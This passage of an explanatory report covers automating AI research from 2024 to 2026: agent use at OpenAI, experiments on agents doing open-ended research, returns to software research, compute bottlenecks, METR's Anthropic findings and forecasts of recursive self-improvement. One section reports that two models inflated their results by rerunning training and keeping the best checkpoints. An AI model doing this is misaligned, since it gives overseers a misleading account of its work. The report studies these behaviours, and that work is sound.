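It is also unclear what would happen if the experts stopped contributing. Cyc's knowledge would have stopped growing almost immediately. A model could keep practising on existing tasks, but it would stop learning from them once it nearly always succeeded. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of chess and Go supply endless new positions and always determine the winner, whereas the rules of an expenses department don't generate new kinds of work. A laboratory could find out by freezing its collection of tasks for a year and measuring how far its models improved, but no laboratory has published such a test, and Mercor's growth suggests that its customers did not want to stop using experts.

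Buyers can test the data they get, which is the clearest difference from Cyc. A laboratory can train one copy of a model with a supplier's data and another without it, then compare their scores. Huxiu reports that Chinese buyers now test each supplier this way and permanently drop those whose data does not help. Cycorp never published results on a public benchmark and gave outsiders no comparable way to find out which of Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions were useful.

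Such tests are only as good as the scores they use, and the same article describes suppliers who sell practice questions that closely resemble public benchmarks. Most work has no public test. Mercor examined 29 benchmarks and found that only 208 of the 923 occupations had even one task with at least five questions. The benchmarks covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or about 5 per cent. Mercor sells tests and gains from pointing out the gap, and it could not count the laboratories' private tests. But where nobody has written a good test, a laboratory cannot easily tell whether its model has learned the job, and its experts must first work out what doing the job well means.

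## Automating AI research and the limits set by computing power, 2024 to 2026

Good tests are hard to write for some jobs, including AI research. A computer can check whether a new program trains a network faster, but it can't easily check whether a question was worth asking or whether the evidence answers it. As agents took over more of the coding, the debate about software bottlenecks shifted to choosing questions and judging evidence. If agents could also find better methods, the supply of human researchers would no longer limit AI software progress.

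The AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most of them also predicted that AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up their field. In May 2026, Clark wrote that AI was good enough "to automate a major component of AI R&D".

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company's researchers use agents. In mid-August they ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown.

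OpenAI classified the agents' work using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work of an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code for a new one. Still, OpenAI reports that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

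OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up by as much as these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

### Research with a score

Agents have done best where a program can score each attempt. In January 2026, for example, a system called TTT-Discover wrote a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on the graphics chips used for AI. The kernel was for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and it was over 15 per cent better than the best human versions. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the engineers who had set the task said TTT-Discover's strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

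The nanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small GPT-2 quickly, records who contributed each improvement. In October 2024 people found one of the largest, Muon, a new way of calculating how to adjust the model's parameters. It cut the training time by 21 per cent. AI systems helped with four later improvements. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline after a large automated search through possible settings.

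Ideas in the speedrun take few resources to test, and the measured time shows whether they worked, so an agent can try hundreds that fail. These results are good evidence that agents can speed up AI research that consists of improving a known measure, which includes a good deal of valuable work on efficiency. They are weaker evidence about work on the scale of Muon, which began as original research into the mathematics of training.

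### Two unpublished papers

A group based at Princeton University tested agents on research without a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One asked how the personas of language models are structured and how far developers can control them. The other asked how a model that works on tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it learned on. The experiment ran as follows:

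1. The papers' authors wrote down their research question without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the question, $3,000 of AI credits, time on GPUs, a computer and access to the web.
3. It had 120 hours to produce a conference paper, and later received 24 more.
4. The original authors reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled the engineering almost entirely alone. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and used hundreds of GPU-hours on experiments. People only set up the runs, extended the deadline, fixed a bug in the program that connected the model to its tools, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The authors found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, but on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1.

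Both agents gave up on good ideas too early. The one studying personas had set aside about 42 hours to explore different methods, but it stopped after five hours, when it had tried one method and seen some basic positive results. The other tested a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their AI credits, although they could see how many were left and had instructions to use them.

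The agents also made poor use of criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes how the agents responded to serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the paper honest without fixing the underlying problems. The reviewers had listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

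If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its scores to train models to do open-ended research by trial and error. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers deserved rejection, so this doesn't show whether it would have recognised a good one. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which gives some reason to doubt it.

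The experiment covers only two questions, and the reviewers, who had their own answers in mind, knew that an AI had written the papers. A conference rejection is also a noisy signal. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS reviewed the same submissions twice, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. But scores of 1 and 2 are well below acceptance, and a repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30 per cent.

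### Rediscovering a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a better training method. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one. They then compared the models' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the recent paper on SDPO.

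On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, Sol achieved only 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. In its notes, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score, even if the method does nothing. Delegating research to a model saves less time if a person has to check every result for such tricks.

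Prior exposure to the solution helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The Princeton group's agents were good at getting experiments to run, but working out why a good idea is not yet working is evidently harder.

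The comparison with people sets a higher bar for the models than it appears to, because Owen and Bye chose a human method that had already succeeded. Researchers who tried to improve training that year and found nothing did not publish papers. A single attempt by a person might also have scored close to zero. The test therefore shows that these models could not produce a good training method on demand, but it does not show how they compare with a typical researcher given the same time and chips.

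### Returns to software research

If agents become good enough to take over AI research, they might cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI software, with no growth in hardware. Whether this can happen depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

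The returns to software research, written r, measure which effect is stronger. Each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power r. A doubling therefore makes software twice as efficient if r is 1, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that any gain in efficiency raises the amount of research done per month by the same factor. Doubling the total research effort takes as much new work as all the work done before, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the previous one. The AI researchers' monthly output also grows by a factor of 2^r with each doubling, so each doubling takes 2/2^r times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

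| Returns (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Software efficiency after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 4 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 64 times |

If r is 0.5, progress continues but keeps slowing. If r is 1.5, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the formula, taken literally, gives infinitely many doublings in 41 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. The table does not show how far off that limit is.

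In a 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that a software intelligence explosion was a real possibility. Davidson expanded on this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He judged the returns "comfortably good enough", meaning that r is above 1, provided computing power does not set a hard limit.

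An estimate of r is only as reliable as the estimate of past software progress behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that total research effort has doubled every year. If software efficiency tripled each year, as some of the best-known estimates imply, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If it grew 1.6-fold each year, as in the race to train a small GPT-2, r is about 0.7. Reasonable readings of the evidence therefore allow both an r above 1, where progress speeds up, and an r below 1, where it fades out.

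Historical data also combine the effects of more AI researchers and more computing power for their experiments, since both grew at the same time. The growth in computing power for experiments would stop if hardware stopped growing.

### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers learn what works in AI by running experiments, which require chips. A million brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. Automated researchers would also need chips to run on, so a company with fixed hardware would have to divide it between running the researchers and running their experiments.

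OpenAI's account contains a little evidence that chips are scarce. In August 2026, new security rules cut the number of GPUs used for one class of experiments with its Astra model by 59 per cent in a week. Experiments with other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers apparently wanted to run more experiments than their chips allowed, although this doesn't show how valuable the waiting experiments were.

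Economists have a standard formula for cases where two inputs can partly replace each other. If L is research labour and K is computing power, each measured relative to today, and both have equal weight, then:

speed of progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity near zero means the inputs must be used in nearly fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. At an elasticity of 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

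Suppose computing power stays fixed, so K is 1, while AI supplies 1,000 times as much research labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula gives 1/(½ × 1/1,000 + ½), which is 1/0.5005, so progress is only almost twice as fast. At an elasticity of 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and progress is about 10 times as fast. The table shows other cases.

| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
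|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 3.0 times | 18 times | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

Small differences in elasticity have little effect at first but a very large one later. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so progress slows down again once more labour can no longer raise the speed.

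### Estimating the elasticity

Researchers at Epoch AI cited a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software-driven acceleration before software became even ten times as efficient, but said they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Davidson reports that estimates from other parts of the economy imply a top speed for AI progress anywhere from about 2 to about 100 times today's.

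Davidson thinks all of these figures exaggerate the bottleneck. The studies usually measure what happens within a year or so, before firms have reorganised around their more abundant input, and studies over longer periods find higher elasticities. The studies also cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by perhaps a factor of two, and he calls extrapolating from these to a factor of 1,000 "heroic". This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but it does not favour either side, because the formula could be wrong in either direction that far from the data.

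He also argues that AI research would gain smarter and faster workers, rather than simply more workers as factories do. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher in a company were as good as its best. This supports his point that ability matters, but the evidence is weak because it consists of eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company.

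His best argument is that research needs experiments, and chips only matter because experiments run on them. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. If so, neither input is fixed. In the formula with an elasticity of 1, labour counts for only half of the research input, so on the earlier account of r, if better software added only labour, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If better software increases labour and the number of experiments at the same rate, the threshold returns to 1.

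A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as big as the training of a leading model, and that the computing power they need does not fall because leading models keep growing. Davidson replies that companies have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that relative size over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. Gundlach and colleagues weaken this reply with their finding that much of the measured progress came from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. Small experiments would have undervalued those improvements, and fixed hardware would end the growth in scale that made them valuable.

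The estimates conflict largely because people disagree about what is fixed. They find that labour and better software can go a long way towards replacing chips when they count all experiments, but not when they count only experiments near the size of the leading models.

Davidson ultimately relies on a judgment about how fast AI software could improve. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would be limited to ten times today's pace, because they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and tune every part of the system. From this he infers that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. In May 2025, he estimated an overall 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

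### A doubling at Anthropic

This debate had little direct evidence until late 2026, when METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

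The evidence is weaker than the interest it aroused. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. In favour of the finding, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI.)

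Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply about researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Capability grows through both training compute and software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to speed up by more than a factor of two for the total to double. If the two had contributed equally, software would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
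2. Software progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these count equally and the elasticity is 1, labour must have grown by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps 10 times as much.

Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is consistent with this finding. But their estimate adds little support, because programmers in METR's first trial had believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

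The second step assumes that Anthropic did not also give its researchers more chips than the old trend would have. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong incentive to do so, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. He uses the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast and computing for research has not changed, labour must have grown 5.3-fold. If labour and computing grew by the same factor, each needed to grow only 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, not 80 per cent. His point about incentives is sound, but outsiders would still need to know how much research computing Anthropic actually added.

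The doubling is also weak evidence of how tight the bottleneck will eventually be. With ten times the labour, the formula predicts that software will improve 2.4 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.71 and 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. Both figures are close to the range Cotra infers, but an elasticity of 0.71 limits the speedup to 6 times, while an elasticity of 1 sets no limit. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

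### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's report changed some forecasts within days. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had described a method for extrapolating the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The method subtracts one from the speed-up and projects how fast the remainder doubles, so a speed-up of 1.5 times would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. The group's forecasts had become only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI researchers.

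In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now thought it likely to arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about the result of attributing 80 per cent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, the same calculation gives less than 1.4 times. The forecasts changed this much because of one partly redacted report about one company, and they could change back as easily.

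Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the Princeton experiment, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they expect fast progress on efficiency and other things a program can score, but do not think this will lead to explosive progress in AI as a whole. They also point out, much as Fred Brooks did about programming tools, that any parts of research that agents cannot speed up would set the overall pace.

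| Source | Forecast | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, May 2025 | 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware | Computing power for experiments, probably biting late |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026 | No date; no explosive progress from scored tasks alone | Judgment in open-ended research, then computing power and real-world data |
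| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028 | Tasks that are hard to automate, and increasingly computing power |
| Owen and Bye, October 2026 | No date; AI is "far from" automating AI research, but progress is exceptionally fast | Finding new methods and getting them to work |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year on a naive extrapolation | Ideas that get harder to find |
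| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | A deliberate slowdown |

The forecasts cover more than one event. OpenAI's automated researcher would still work under supervision, while Forethought's estimate concerns what happens after AI has taken over the research. OpenAI could reach its goal on time without an intelligence explosion following, if computing power proved hard to replace.

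Cotra's entry is the most extreme, and she calls it a naive extrapolation, not a prediction. It requires AI's contribution to research to keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find. Kapoor and Narayanan's case depends partly on failures that may not last. By December, newer models had overtaken the ones used by the agents they studied, and Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and better models. A model with better judgment could arrive within months, but adding computing power takes longer because it requires making chips and building data centres.
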